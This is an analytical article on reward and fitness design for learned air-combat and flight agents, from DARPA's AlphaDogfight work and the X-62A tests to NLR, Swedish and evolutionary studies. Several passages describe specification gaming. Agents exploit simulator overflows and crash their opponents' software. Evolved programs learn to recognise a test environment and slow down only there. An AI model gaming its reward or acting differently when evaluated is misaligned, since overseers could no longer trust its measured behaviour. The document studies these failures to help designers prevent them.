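DeMay and colleagues trained their most advanced practice opponent, AlphaMav0, through self-play and a curriculum. They did this instead of using shaped rewards, which they warned could encourage unintended behaviour. The training system ranked the agents with Elo ratings, as in chess, and moved the curriculum one step closer to the real contest each time the newest agent reached the required win rate.

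Lockheed Martin's near victories fit that warning fairly well, though the tenfold health changed the training fights rather than the reward. A curriculum can introduce the same kind of error, since its early stages also differ from the real task. The two methods overlapped, since Lockheed Martin's program also started with easy opponents and later fought its own earlier versions, among some thirty other opponents. DeMay and colleagues don't report how AlphaMav0 fared against the finalists, so we can't tell from the Trials which approach works better.

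### Adding the missing rules for real flight

"We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone," Javorsek told Fortune (2020). ACE moved its agents into the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 from the Air Force Test Pilot School. AI agents began flying it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it fought a human-flown F-16 over two weeks.

The contest-era agents had not yet learned the safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, or the rules for training fights, Defense News (2024) reports. Before the live flights, the developers added structural limits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, and the agents had to fly safely in simulation repeatedly. They also had to follow norms for avoiding the ground and other aircraft, according to The Debrief.

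The flight tests started with defensive flying and moved on to attacks, including nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots aboard the X-62A switched between agents and never had to take over. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the school is located, the work involved 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

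Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said that the agents broke none of the training rules. That is good evidence that they could learn the rules, but an agent that kept its distance would also have broken none. Officials withheld the number of wins, which would show whether the agents also fought well. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then managed ACE, told Breaking Defense (2024) that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the testing.

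Partial evidence came in May 2024, after Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft. He called the contest between the AI and a pilot with more than 2,000 flight hours "roughly an even fight", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Fortune (2024) wrote that some versions were already beating human pilots. A drop from 5–0 to an even fight would be expected if the simulator had overstated the agents' ability, but it could equally reflect different agents, a different pilot or the new safety rules. Whether the agents still used anything like Heron's head-on attack under those rules is not public. The closest reported distance, 2,000 feet, is inside the contest's engagement zone but twenty times Heron's narrowest margin.

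The X-62A tests kept one of the contest's artificial features. The agents received the opponent's state directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, and did not have to work it out from radar or cameras, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* by Search (2025), a test pilot. The paper describes two programmes meant to address this. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) plans to involve several aircraft and give agents incomplete and uncertain information, and the Air Force's VENOM plans to give them data from the sensors of ordinary F-16s.

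### Penalties inside the reward and limits outside it

A designer can add a safety rule to the reward as a penalty, as Lockheed Martin did for low flying. The agent may still break the rule if doing so raises its expected reward by more than the penalty lowers it. A separate system can instead override the agent regardless of its reward. The X-62A has a safety trip system of this general kind, and an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credited it with letting the team fly, update and refly agents within hours.

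In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe Guardrails, a gentler version that they flew on the same aircraft. The system stores a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, and continually predicts how close the aircraft would come to a limit if it began that manoeuvre now. While the margin is large, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the system blends in more of the backup manoeuvre, which has full control when no margin remains.

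In fourteen tests over five flights, Guardrails held the aircraft inside limits on g-force, altitude and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The pilot was human in every test, and a learned agent searches for reward far more persistently than a test pilot with a list of planned violations, so the result may not carry over completely. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), put a related filter around a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only on a computer model of the X-62A. Either filter enforces only the limits that someone has written down, so it could stop a Heron-style pass at 500 feet but does not assess whether the attack was worth making.

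### Missile evasion in 2025

The X-62A's next published tests were of missile avoidance rather than dogfighting. In a 2025 project called Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained agents to dodge missiles. The training used billions of simulated missions, according to a company press release quoted in The Aviationist (2026). According to Aerospace America, the engineers built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations whose conditions varied at random, hoping that real flight would fall within the range the agents had practised. Varying the conditions makes it harder for an agent to rely on a quirk of one simulator, which was Javorsek's worry about the contest.

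The best agents advanced through increasingly realistic simulations, and at least five reached the aircraft, which made about half a dozen flights in the autumn. The missiles were simulated. An agent flew until it dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit, and then the crew took over.

Most of the manoeuvres looked familiar to the pilots, but in one case an agent went left by banking right and pushing the nose down, so that the crew floated in their seats through a wide outside turn. A pilot would not normally choose this, but that alone doesn't make it an exploit, and the same is true of Heron's gun attacks. The team judged the project by whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to the aircraft, not by how many missiles the agents escaped, since some scenarios allowed no escape. The participants who spoke to Aerospace America agreed that it did carry over.

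## Missile combat beyond visual range: rewarding the hit, the shot or the lesson

In a gunfight, an agent finds out almost at once whether a shot did any damage, but missile combat beyond visual range is much slower. *BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator in which aircraft fight at distances of up to 100 kilometres. Launching a missile takes a single decision, but the agent makes many others during the two to four minutes the missile is in flight. A reward at the end doesn't show which of them mattered.

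Discounting adds to the difficulty. If an agent acts once a second with a discount factor of 0.99, a hit three minutes away counts for about 16% of its full value. With a factor of 0.95, it counts for about 0.01%. Acting less often reduces this loss. Scukins and colleagues' agent decided once every ten seconds in one-on-one fights, and at that rate a factor of 0.95 would preserve about 40% of the value.

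They also took the launch decision away from the agent. Although they call the timing of a shot crucial, the simulator in their trial fired automatically whenever the launch conditions were right, which left the agent less to explore. The agent learned to win more fights than it lost against one scripted opponent, always from the same starting position. This suggests that it learned to manoeuvre and evade, but the trial did not test whether it could learn when to shoot.

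Luck is the other problem. Suppose one tactic leads to shots with an 80% probability of kill (the chance that the missile destroys its target) and another leads to shots with a 60% probability. If an agent tries each tactic once, the better one earns the higher reward only 32% of the time. The two tie 56% of the time, and the worse one earns more in the other 12%. Repeating each fight would average out the luck, but 100 repeats would take 100 times the computing. *Towards Adaptive Training of Agent-based Sparring Partners for Fighter Pilots* (2016) similarly reports that standard Bayesian optimisation, a search method for problems where each trial takes a lot of time or computing, performed poorly when the performance measure was highly volatile.

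### Three rewards for the same fight

Researchers at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) tried rewarding the quality of a shot instead of its result. *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations* (Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, 2015) compares this reward with two others, and Toubman's doctoral thesis, *Calculated Moves* (2020), gives a fuller account.

In both, two learning aircraft fought one scripted opponent, which had four versions. The basic version patrolled and attacked when it detected the pair, the close-range version held its fire until it was nearer, and the evasive version also tried to dodge missiles. The mixed version picked one of these tactics at random and kept that tactic until it lost.

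The pair learned by dynamic scripting, a form of reinforcement learning that builds a script for each aircraft's behaviour from if–then rules written by people. For example, if the aircraft detects an incoming missile, then it turns right by 180 degrees. Each rule has a weight that sets its chance of appearing in the next script. After a fight, the reward raises or lowers the weights of the rules that contributed.

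The win–loss reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The expert reward added credit for using missiles and time well:

- After a win, the pair earned 0.75, plus up to 0.125 for firing few missiles and up to 0.125 for winning quickly.
- After a loss, it earned up to 0.125 for firing many missiles and up to 0.125 for surviving longer.

The reasoning was that a losing pair that fired many shots had at least created chances for itself. Losses scored at most 0.25 and wins at least 0.75, so the extra terms could never make a loss score higher than a win.

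For the shot-quality reward, the researchers made the missiles harmless. A missile that reached its target earned credit according to its probability of kill, and the fight went on. If *P*<sub>n</sub> is that probability for the *n*th missile to arrive, from either side, its credit is

$$r_n=P_n\left(1-\sum_{m<n}r_m\right)=P_n\prod_{m<n}(1-P_m).$$

In Toubman's example, a first missile with a 10% chance earns 0.1. A second with an 80% chance earns 80% of the remaining 0.9, or 0.72. Each aircraft in the pair received the total for both.

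The product on the right is the probability that missile *n* scores the first hit, if each missile hits or misses independently. The side with the first hit won in these experiments, so the pair's total was its chance of winning, given the shots both sides had taken. The shot-quality reward is therefore a less noisy estimate of the same goal, and a much closer proxy for it than an angle or a range.

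### The expert reward did not beat counting wins

Toubman's thesis reports 150 runs for each reward against each opponent. A run had 100 fights, or 150 against the evasive and mixed opponents, where learning took longer. That comes to 75,000 fights per reward, although the thesis gives this number as the total for the whole experiment. Toubman measures learning speed by the turning point, which is counted in fights, so a lower number means faster learning.

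| Reward | Basic | Close-range | Evasive | Mixed | Mean win rate | Mean turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win–loss | 71.5% | 64.5% | 57.1% | 60.9% | 63.5% | 27.8 |
| Expert | 72.8% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 58.6% | 62.5% | 30.4 |
| Shot quality | 79.2% | 72.3% | 68.3% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 26.9 |

The shot-quality reward raised the mean win rate by eight percentage points over the win–loss reward, a relative gain that Toubman reports as 12.6%, but it did not make learning detectably faster. The expert reward produced about the same win rate as the win–loss reward, and learning with it was significantly slower than with the shot-quality reward. In the 2015 paper, the shot-quality reward's advantage was 10.9% to 15.0% over the win–loss reward, depending on the opponent, and 10.0% to 19.4% over the expert reward.

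Toubman attributes the expert reward's poor showing to its terms for missiles and time. The thesis's rule for updating weights suggests something more specific. A reward *r* changes a rule's weight by

$$\Delta w=\max\left(100(r-0.5),\,-25\right).$$

Every reward from 0 to 0.25 lowers a rule's weight by 25, and every loss under the expert reward falls in that range. If the program followed the printed formula, the credit for firing more missiles or surviving longer in a loss never affected learning, although Toubman had introduced it so that the pair could learn from defeats. The extra terms did affect learning from wins, since a slow win that used every missile added only 25 to a rule's weight, while any win under the win–loss reward added 50.

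Under the same formula, the shot-quality reward also sets a stricter standard than the win–loss reward, so some of the improvement may have come from that and not from removing luck. If a script's shots always give the pair a 40% chance of winning, the win–loss reward adds 50 to its rules in 40% of fights and subtracts 25 in the rest, for an average gain of 5. The shot-quality reward subtracts 10 every time. The break-even chance of winning is one third under the win–loss reward and one half under the shot-quality reward. An experiment could separate the two effects by changing the update rule so that both rewards had the same break-even point, but neither study did this.

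### What the win rate could not check

Toubman judged all three rewards by win rate, which is the same quantity the win–loss reward used in training. The shot-quality reward is a different number, but it and the win rate both depend on the same formula for the probability of kill, so the win rate could not reveal a fault in that formula.

The formula changed considerably between the two publications. In the 2015 paper, the hit probability falls in a straight line from 1 at launch to 0 after 80 kilometres of flight, so a missile that has flown 50 kilometres has a 37.5% chance of hitting. In the thesis, the same missile is certain to destroy its target, and the probability drops steeply only after 63 kilometres. An agent that learned from the thesis's curve would not improve its hit chance by getting closer than 50 kilometres. If real missiles followed the 2015 line, the agent would miss with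 most of its shots from that distance despite scoring perfectly in training. Toubman and colleagues acknowledge that their model was highly abstracted and that real training would need a more complex one.

Neither the reward nor the win rate accounted for what happened after the first hit, which leaves a gap that a learner could exploit. Neither study looked for such behaviour, so what follows is an argument rather than a finding.

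Suppose the pair can attack from close range or from a distance. In a close attack, its missile arrives first with a 90% chance of a kill, but the opponent's missile is already in the air and arrives five seconds later, also with a 90% chance. In a distant attack, the pair's missile has only a 70% chance, but the shooter turns away early enough to escape the opponent's missile. The shot-quality reward is 0.9 for the close attack and 0.7 for the distant one, and the win rates would be 90% and 70%. In a real fight, the opponent's missile may keep flying after the opponent is destroyed. If it does, the close attack also loses an aircraft 90% of the time. An air force that valued its own aircraft as highly as the enemy's would then gain nothing on average from the close attack and 0.7 of an aircraft from the distant one.

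A reward based only on the quality of an agent's own shots would be easier to exploit than Toubman's formula, which at least gives the pair less credit when a dangerous enemy missile arrives before its own. Under the simpler reward, an agent could fly through enemy fire to a perfect launch position without penalty if neither side's missiles did damage in training. The designer could close both gaps by letting every missile finish its flight and then subtracting the expected losses from the expected kills.

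Rewarding only the final outcome can also set the wrong penalties for different failures. Scukins and colleagues give their agent 1 for shooting the opponent down and −1 for being shot down, hitting the ground or running out of time. The penalty for running out of time discourages stalling, but it also makes escaping as bad as being shot down. An agent that attacks with a probability *p* of winning has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, which is higher than −1 for any *p* above 0. To maximize its reward, the agent should therefore attack even with a 5% chance of winning, when a pilot should usually go home.

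In a separate exercise, Scukins and colleagues rewarded an agent for the distance by which a missile missed it, with zero for a hit. A pilot mainly cares whether the missile misses at all, but under this reward an agent that escapes by ten kilometres in nine cases out of ten and is hit in the tenth averages nine kilometres, so it outscores one that always escapes by five. The agent does not seem to have learned to take such risks. It dived into denser air, which slows a missile, and flew away from the launch point, as pilots practise in training. But the published learning curves show the average miss distance, the same quantity as the reward, and an average could hide occasional hits.

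### Winning as a proxy for teaching

The NLR agents were meant to be opponents and allies for pilots in training simulators. Toubman writes that the best behaviour for such an agent may be whatever gives the trainees the most training value. None of the three rewards measures training value. Toubman and colleagues explain that real training needs realistic behaviour, but that they rewarded optimal behaviour because it is easier to quantify.

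This mismatch is common. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* finds that most of the studies it reviews aim to improve pilot training, but says there is "a long way to go" before the agents achieve this. For example, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2023) base an agent's rewards on operational measures in *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*. They intend the agent to help pilots improve, but had not yet compared it with a real pilot.

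Källström, Granlund and Heintz, a group in Sweden, asked pilots what they wanted from such agents. For *Design of Simulation-Based Pilot Training Systems Using Machine Learning Agents*, they interviewed three experienced pilots and surveyed 25 who had 4 to 22 years of experience. The pilots rated the importance of various qualities from 1 to 10, and challenging opponents got a low median score for basic training but high ones for training in tactics and full missions. A pilot learning to use a new sensor may need an opponent that just flies a fixed route.

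The pilots did not want an opponent that flew perfectly, even in advanced training. They said that human role-players adapt to a trainee's level and sometimes make small, deliberate mistakes that the trainee is expected to exploit. A reward for winning penalises those mistakes. The pilots also wanted to be able to explain an agent's decisions after a fight, such as why it fired when it did, and a win rate does not measure whether they can.

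Källström and colleagues propose giving the agent several rewards, such as for good position, missile hits, staying undetected and saving resources. A utility function then combines them according to the priorities for a given exercise. They add that the reward for an agent acting as a trainer must also include the trainees' learning needs. For very challenging opponents, they share DeMay and colleagues' worry about shaped rewards and suggest rewarding only the win.

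It is hard to measure what a trainee has learned. The group later proposed a second agent that would choose the content of training sessions and be rewarded based on changes in trainees' performance over time. This reward is closer to the purpose of training than winning is, but, as with the Good Stick Index, it is hard to tell skill from familiarity with the test. An agent rewarded for improvement could also make sessions very hard at first and easy later, so that scores rose without anyone learning much. This too is hypothetical, because nobody in these studies trained an agent on such a reward.

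### What the Swedish experiments measured

Källström and Heintz (2019) tested agents with adjustable priorities in *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Effective Pilot Training*, using the tactical software from Saab's Gripen flight simulators. An agent had to fly to a target with one air defence system in the way. The agent received separate rewards for progress towards the target, for time and for staying out of the system's 20-kilometre range. A setting, θ, controlled the balance between speed and safety.

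The time penalty was 0.5 per second with a weight of θ. The exposure penalty grew with the square of the distance inside the danger zone, and its weight was presumably 1 − θ. The paper prints θ − 1, which would reward the agent for flying into the defences. If the distances are in kilometres, the weighted penalties for a second directly over the air defence system are 0.20 for exposure and 0.475 for time at θ = 0.95. At θ = 0.75 they are 1.00 and 0.375, so a detour becomes more attractive.

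Källström and Heintz trained separate agents for three settings and compared them with a single tunable agent that received θ as an input. Both approaches produced routes with high, medium and low risk. Over five training runs, the tunable agent earned about as much reward as the separate ones at the two riskier settings. It did worse at the most cautious setting because one of the five trained copies failed to reach the target. An instructor could therefore change how much risk such an agent takes without retraining it, but would have to test each setting first. The experiment had no trainees or missile fights, and its measure of success was the training reward.

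Källström and colleagues describe another trial, in which people did take part. Three agents learned to intercept three intruders, sharing a reward that rose as the nearest defender to each intruder got closer. A person then replaced one agent. The three participants were simulator engineers, two of them experienced pilots but not fighter pilots, and each flew five times. Teams with a person earned slightly more reward than teams of agents alone. When a person and an agent chased the same intruder, the agent was sometimes slow to switch to another.

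The agents also turned almost constantly, whereas people more often flew straight. Källström and colleagues attribute this partly to a reward that did not discourage aggressive control, and partly to the low-level controls the agents had to learn to use. The turning had little effect on the reward, but it made the agents less believable as pilots, which matters in a training simulator.

*Adaptive Agent-Based Simulation for Individualized Training* (Källström, 2020) reports that the same approach could adjust an agent's competitiveness and risk-taking in simple grid worlds. It also outlines plans for two-against-two fights in which pilots in simulators would replace some of the agents. These fights were meant to show how well people and agents cooperate and how robust the agents' behaviour is. To find out whether pilots learn from the agents, researchers would also have to compare how pilots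 trained with and without them perform against opponents new to both groups.

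## Evolved tactics and the choice of fitness function

In a long missile fight, it is hard to determine which of a reinforcement learning agent's many decisions led to a hit. Evolutionary search avoids this problem because it ranks candidates by a score for the whole fight, without scoring individual actions.

Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, describe the usual cycle for evolving robot controllers. Each controller drives a real or simulated robot for a test period and receives a score. The search then makes new controllers by copying the highest scorers with random changes, called mutations, or by combining parts of two parents, and tests them in the same way. Nelson and colleagues consider the fitness function "often the limiting factor" in how good the controllers become. When it can no longer separate better controllers from worse ones,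 the scores level off.

### What a ranking changes

If the search selects by rank, only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score has no effect. The search also doesn't discount later points unless the designer builds a discount factor into the fitness function. Without discounting, stalling is harder to prevent. For example, a candidate might earn 0.9 points for each step it tracks its opponent, in a fight of up to 200 steps, and be able to shoot successfully at any time. Tracking for 199 steps and then shooting earns about 179 points more than shooting at once, however much the kill is worth. In reinforcement learning, discounting could make the quick kill the better choice. In an evolutionary search without it, the designer has to subtract points for time taken.

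The shaping method of Ng, Harada and Russell, which rewards an agent for progress, doesn't help an evolutionary search. If all candidates start from the same position and the final potential is zero, the added rewards shift every score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. A designer who wants to favour candidates that get behind the opponent but never fire must include position in the fitness function.

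### Luck and loopholes among the top scorers

Suppose a search tests 100 candidates. In the long run, 90 of them would win half their fights and the other 10 would win 70%. Each candidate flies five fights, and the search keeps those that win all five. On average it keeps 2.8 of the weaker candidates and 1.7 of the stronger ones. The survivors have perfect records, but their long-run win rate is about 57%.

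Longer tests help. If each candidate flies 20 fights and needs 15 wins, the search keeps an average of 1.9 weaker candidates and 4.2 better ones, but uses four times as much computation.

A candidate might also trigger a simulator fault that credits it with a win every time. If the search keeps only the top scorer and breaks ties at random, the five-fight test selects this candidate about one time in five, because several lucky candidates tie with it. With 20 fights, the search selects it more than 99% of the time. Extra testing reduces the effect of luck, but it also makes the search more likely to select a reliable exploit.

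*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field. Lehman, Clune and colleagues write that evolution readily finds such exploits because exploiting a loophole in the measure is often simpler than achieving the real task, and they compare the results to Goodhart's law. The organisers chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the sample doesn't show how often evolution goes wrong.

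One of the stories is relevant to held-out measures. Charles Ofria, who studies evolving computer programs, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. Ofria then randomised the inputs, but the programs evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

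Ofria's test was separate from the environment where the programs ran, but they adapted to it because its results determined which of them survived. Fighters could adapt to a set of reserved opponents in the same way if a search used win rate against those opponents to choose which fighters to copy.

### New manoeuvres for an experimental fighter

A wing stalls and loses much of its lift when it meets the air at too steep an angle (a high angle of attack). The X-31, an experimental fighter, could keep manoeuvring beyond that point. Researchers used evolution to look for tactics that would exploit this ability, in a project that Smith, Dike and colleagues continued in *Classifier systems in combat* (2000).

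Their program was a learning classifier system, which uses a set of if–then rules. People wrote the rules in Toubman's experiments, but here a genetic algorithm breeds new rules from the more successful ones. Breeding single rules brings back some of the difficulty of assigning credit, because many rules contribute to one fight. *Learning Sequential Decision Rules* describes how to get around this by applying the genetic algorithm to whole tactical plans.

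In the project's earlier experiments, only the X-31 learned. It fought simulated one-on-one battles against a conventional fighter that used a fixed strategy, and the evolved manoeuvres let it use its post-stall abilities successfully. Test pilots judged the results favourably, which is useful evidence because their standards for a good manoeuvre don't depend on the fitness function. The project aimed to discover new tactics, not to fly an aircraft with the evolved rules, so people could discard an absurd manoeuvre before anyone relied on it.

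The pilots objected to the opponent's fixed strategy. A hard turn beyond the stall uses up airspeed, so an opponent that adapts might learn to survive the first shot and then attack the slow X-31. The search may never encounter that reply against a fixed strategy, so the manoeuvre may look safer than it is.

Smith and colleagues responded by letting both aircraft learn. Both developed interesting strategies, but it became hard to tell whether either was improving. Researchers call this the red queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Made-up win rates for the X-31 illustrate the difficulty:

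| X-31 rules | Opponent from generation 10 | Opponent from generation 50 |
|---|---|---|
| From generation 10 | 50% | 30% |
| From generation 50 | 70% | 50% |

In this table, both sides have improved, since each side's later version beats the other's earlier version. But each side fights only its contemporary during the search, so the record shows 50% at both stages. If the 30% and 70% were swapped, each side would have become worse against the other's old tactics, and the record would look the same.

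Researchers can fill in the other two cells by saving old opponents and running extra fights. Even then, improvement against earlier opponents from the same search doesn't show that the tactics would work against a pilot.

### A weighted score for planning an air strike

Military planners usually want several things at once, and a fitness function has to combine them into one number. In *Evolving Command, Control, Communications, Computers, and Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance (C4ISR) Decisions*, Porto and Fogel (2002) describe such a function, which they developed for the US Air Force. Their company had used software to evolve plans for tanks and other ground forces in military simulations, and they adapted it to plan a strike by a single aircraft.

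The aircraft had to attack two targets, avoid three surface-to-air missile sites and return to its base. Each candidate was a route made of several straight segments. Mutations could add, remove or change segments, or join parts of two routes. The program scored all the routes, discarded the worst and repeated the process.

In one set of runs, Porto and Fogel also placed a no-fly zone near the base. Their printed scores show how the best route changed between the 9th generation and the 206th:

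| Component | Weight | Points, generation 9 | Points, generation 206 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to targets | 10 | 4.55 | 9.97 |
| Avoiding damage to own aircraft | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Strategic influence | 3 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Saving fuel | 2 | 1.30 | 1.19 |
| Reaching a goal position (unused) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative survival | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement penalty | 5 | −0.53 | 0 |
| Total | | 8.50 | 14.51 |

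The program estimates damage and survival from the chance of a kill at each moment. If *P*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that enemy *i* destroys aircraft *j* during a time step, and *a*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 when that enemy is shooting at it and 0 otherwise, the aircraft's probability of surviving to the next step is

$$S_{k+1}=S_k\prod_i\left(1-a_{ij}P_{ij}\right).$$

An aircraft that faces a 10% risk at each of five steps therefore has a 59% chance of surviving all five. In the test runs, this component had a weight of zero, but damage to the aircraft still counted separately.

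Strategic influence is a measure of how much territory each side could threaten. The calculation treats the map like a metal plate, with friendly units as hot points and enemy units as cold ones, and lets the heat spread until the temperatures settle. Terrain changes how well the plate conducts, so a tank in the mountains influences a smaller area than one in a field. A force can gain influence without destroying anything, so an AI might be able to raise its score without fighting, as some StarCraft agents did. In the strike tests, influence contributed so little that it could hardly have distorted the result.

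### What the search produced and what the weights allowed

Without the no-fly zone, the best route in the first generation reached one target. By the 17th generation, the best route avoided every missile site and passed near the second target as well. By the 44th, it passed directly over both targets. With the no-fly zone, the best route in the 206th generation reached both targets and avoided all the danger areas.

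The best route in the 9th generation crossed the no-fly zone to hit one target. Porto and Fogel explain that the score for the target outweighed the penalty. They describe the movement penalty as a term for ground forces, but it was −0.53 for this route and zero for the later route around the zone. It therefore probably included the no-fly penalty, which would have had to be more than eight times as large to cancel the 4.55 points for damage.

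The penalty was deliberately soft, so that early routes could cross the zone and later mutations could correct them. This worked because a legal route to both targets existed. If the only route to a target had crossed the zone, the same weights would have favoured crossing it. Where the zone is another country's airspace, a planner would need a hard limit, which the software could also impose by cancelling the score of any route that entered.

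The weights also give little value to the aircraft's survival. With points like those in the table, and none for a destroyed aircraft's condition, a route that destroys both targets but is then certain to lose the aircraft would score about 11.5. A route that destroys one target and brings the aircraft home would score about 9.0, so the search would favor the first route. This trade-off did not arise in the test runs, because the best routes could hit both targets and stay out of missile range.

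The program scores a team by adding up its members' scores, weighted by priority. Porto and Fogel acknowledge that a plan could therefore score well by giving one vehicle an excellent route and the others much worse ones. For example, two equally important aircraft that score 14 and 4 would outrank a pair that score 8.5 each.

### Who sets the weights

The company used a procedure called the Valuated State Space Approach to decide what a mission was worth. Its staff interviewed influential people in the client's organisation, who rated each aim from 0 (no importance) to 10 (paramount importance). They also divided each aim into levels of achievement and gave each level a value. The staff compared the answers, resolved any significant differences and obtained approval from those responsible.

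This procedure makes the client's priorities explicit, but the client also has to decide how to combine them. Porto and Fogel explain that a weighted arithmetic mean suits missions where success in one respect can make up for failure in another. If failure in any respect ruins the mission, they recommend a weighted geometric mean, which raises each achievement to a power that reflects its importance and then multiplies the results.

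The choice can reverse a decision. Take only the damage to the targets, with a weight of 10, and the safety of the aircraft, with a weight of 3:

| Route | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys both targets, loses the aircraft | 0.77 | 0 |
| Does 45% of the possible damage, returns safely | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The strike tests used a weighted sum, which ranks routes in the same order as the arithmetic mean. A commander could approve every weight in an interview without realising that, in the sum, a second target offsets the loss of an aircraft.

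The tests could not show whether the weights were good, because Porto and Fogel judged the routes by the fitness score and by how the routes looked on the map. The score was also approximate, because running the full simulation for every route would have taken too long. It treated turns as instantaneous, and its fuel tables ignored the extra fuel used in climbing and turning. Porto and Fogel recommended comparing later versions with human plans and having people compete against the program, both of which would have been independent checks.

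### Perfect landings from a numerical overflow

Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment failed because of the simulator. As Lehman and colleagues report, he was evolving software to slow aircraft landing on a carrier. An aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls their pressure. The software has to stop the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on it, the hook, the cable or the pilot.

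Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bugs in the evolutionary program and began to suspect the simulator. Some candidates were creating forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does after its highest reading. A candidate whose force would have wrecked the aircraft therefore earned a perfect score for keeping forces low. Feldt contributed to the collection, so the account is first-hand.

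The aim of low stress was sensible, and different weights would not have fixed the overflow. A physics check could have caught it. An aircraft that lands at 70 metres per second and stops within 100 metres must decelerate at an average of about 2.5 times the acceleration of gravity, so a simulated landing that does this with almost no force is impossible. Feldt noticed the fault because the results were suspiciously good. A smaller error that improved scores by a few per cent might have gone unnoticed.

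Even a fitness function that counts wins can reward a program for exploiting faulty software. Lehman and colleagues also describe a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas at Austin, in which programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved program learned to place a piece extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The contest rules counted these as wins, although they had nothing to do with playing well.

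### Combining evolution with reinforcement learning in 2026

Designers can also combine reinforcement learning with evolution. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, from May 2026, trains two aircraft to fight two others with long-range missiles. Most of the training is reinforcement learning, but every 20 episodes an evolutionary step searches for improvements that reinforcement learning may have missed.

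Each aircraft's reward is

$$r=0.3\,r_{\text{result}}+0.4\left(1-\frac{ATA}{180^\circ}\right)e^{-d/D}-0.3\,m\,e^{-d_m/D_s}.$$

The first term, the result, is 1,000 points for victory or −1,000 for defeat at the end of the fight. The second term rewards an aircraft for pointing at an enemy at distance *d*, with more reward at closer range. The third applies when a missile is approaching (*m* = 1) and grows as the missile's distance, *d*<sub>m</sub>, shrinks. *D* and *D*<sub>s</sub> set how quickly the second and third terms fade with distance.

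When both the enemy and its missile are very close, an aircraft that points at the enemy receives up to 0.4 for its aim and loses up to 0.3 for the threat. If it turns directly away, it immediately loses the reward for aim but is still in danger. These two terms could encourage an aircraft to keep attacking when it should evade. In the fight that the paper illustrates, however, the trained agents avoided the missiles first, then turned to attack and launched at close range.

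In the evolutionary step, the system makes five altered copies of the current policy. The copies and the original each fly ten fights. The fitness of a policy is

$$F=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{\text{fights}}\;\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{\text{aircraft}}r_t,$$

which is the discounted reward of both aircraft, averaged over the ten fights. The fitness is thus the training reward added up for the team. The evolutionary step can discover behaviour that ordinary training would miss, but it cannot correct a fault in the reward, because it selects for the same fault.

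The discount factor affects how much this fitness depends on winning. Suppose the agents act once a second and win after five minutes. Without discounting, the victory is worth 600 points to the team, while aiming and closing in earn at most 240. With a discount factor of 0.99, the victory is worth about 29 points and the positional reward up to 76. With 0.999, the figures are about 444 and 207. The designers could have given the result more weight by leaving the discount out of the fitness.

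With only ten fights, luck also has a large effect on the scores. If the five copies were only as good as the original, the best of them would still outscore it about five times in six, because there are five of them. The system accepts the best copy only if it leads by more than 5 points. But changing one of the ten results from defeat to victory can raise the average by as much as 120 points before discounting, so this margin filters out little of the luck.

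Two features limit the damage. The system retests the original alongside each new set of copies, so a lucky score doesn't persist. It also moves the original only part of the way towards the winning copy, by a fraction that shrinks during training. When the researchers removed the evolutionary update, learning was noticeably slower at the start, which suggests that the update helps despite the noise.

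They also used win rates to manage the training opponents. A policy joins the pool of opponents once it wins more than a set share of its fights against a fixed, rule-based program, and the opponents become harder when the agents win over half. During training, the win rate settled at around 90%. The final policy also had the advantage in 1,000 fights against each of the other learning methods. These wins are a better check than the average reward, although the reward also counts wins.

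Another version, trained only against opponents of fixed difficulty, also reached a high win rate. The paper attributes this mainly to overfitting, meaning the agents had adapted to a single strategy. The test pilots had pointed out the same weakness in the X-31 experiments.

The system could instead select copies by their win rate and use the angles only in the reinforcement learning reward. A copy that gained reward without winning more fights would then have no advantage in the evolutionary step. But the system now runs ten fights per policy, so a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 100 fights per policy.

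## Combat games: StarCraft agents that scored without fighting

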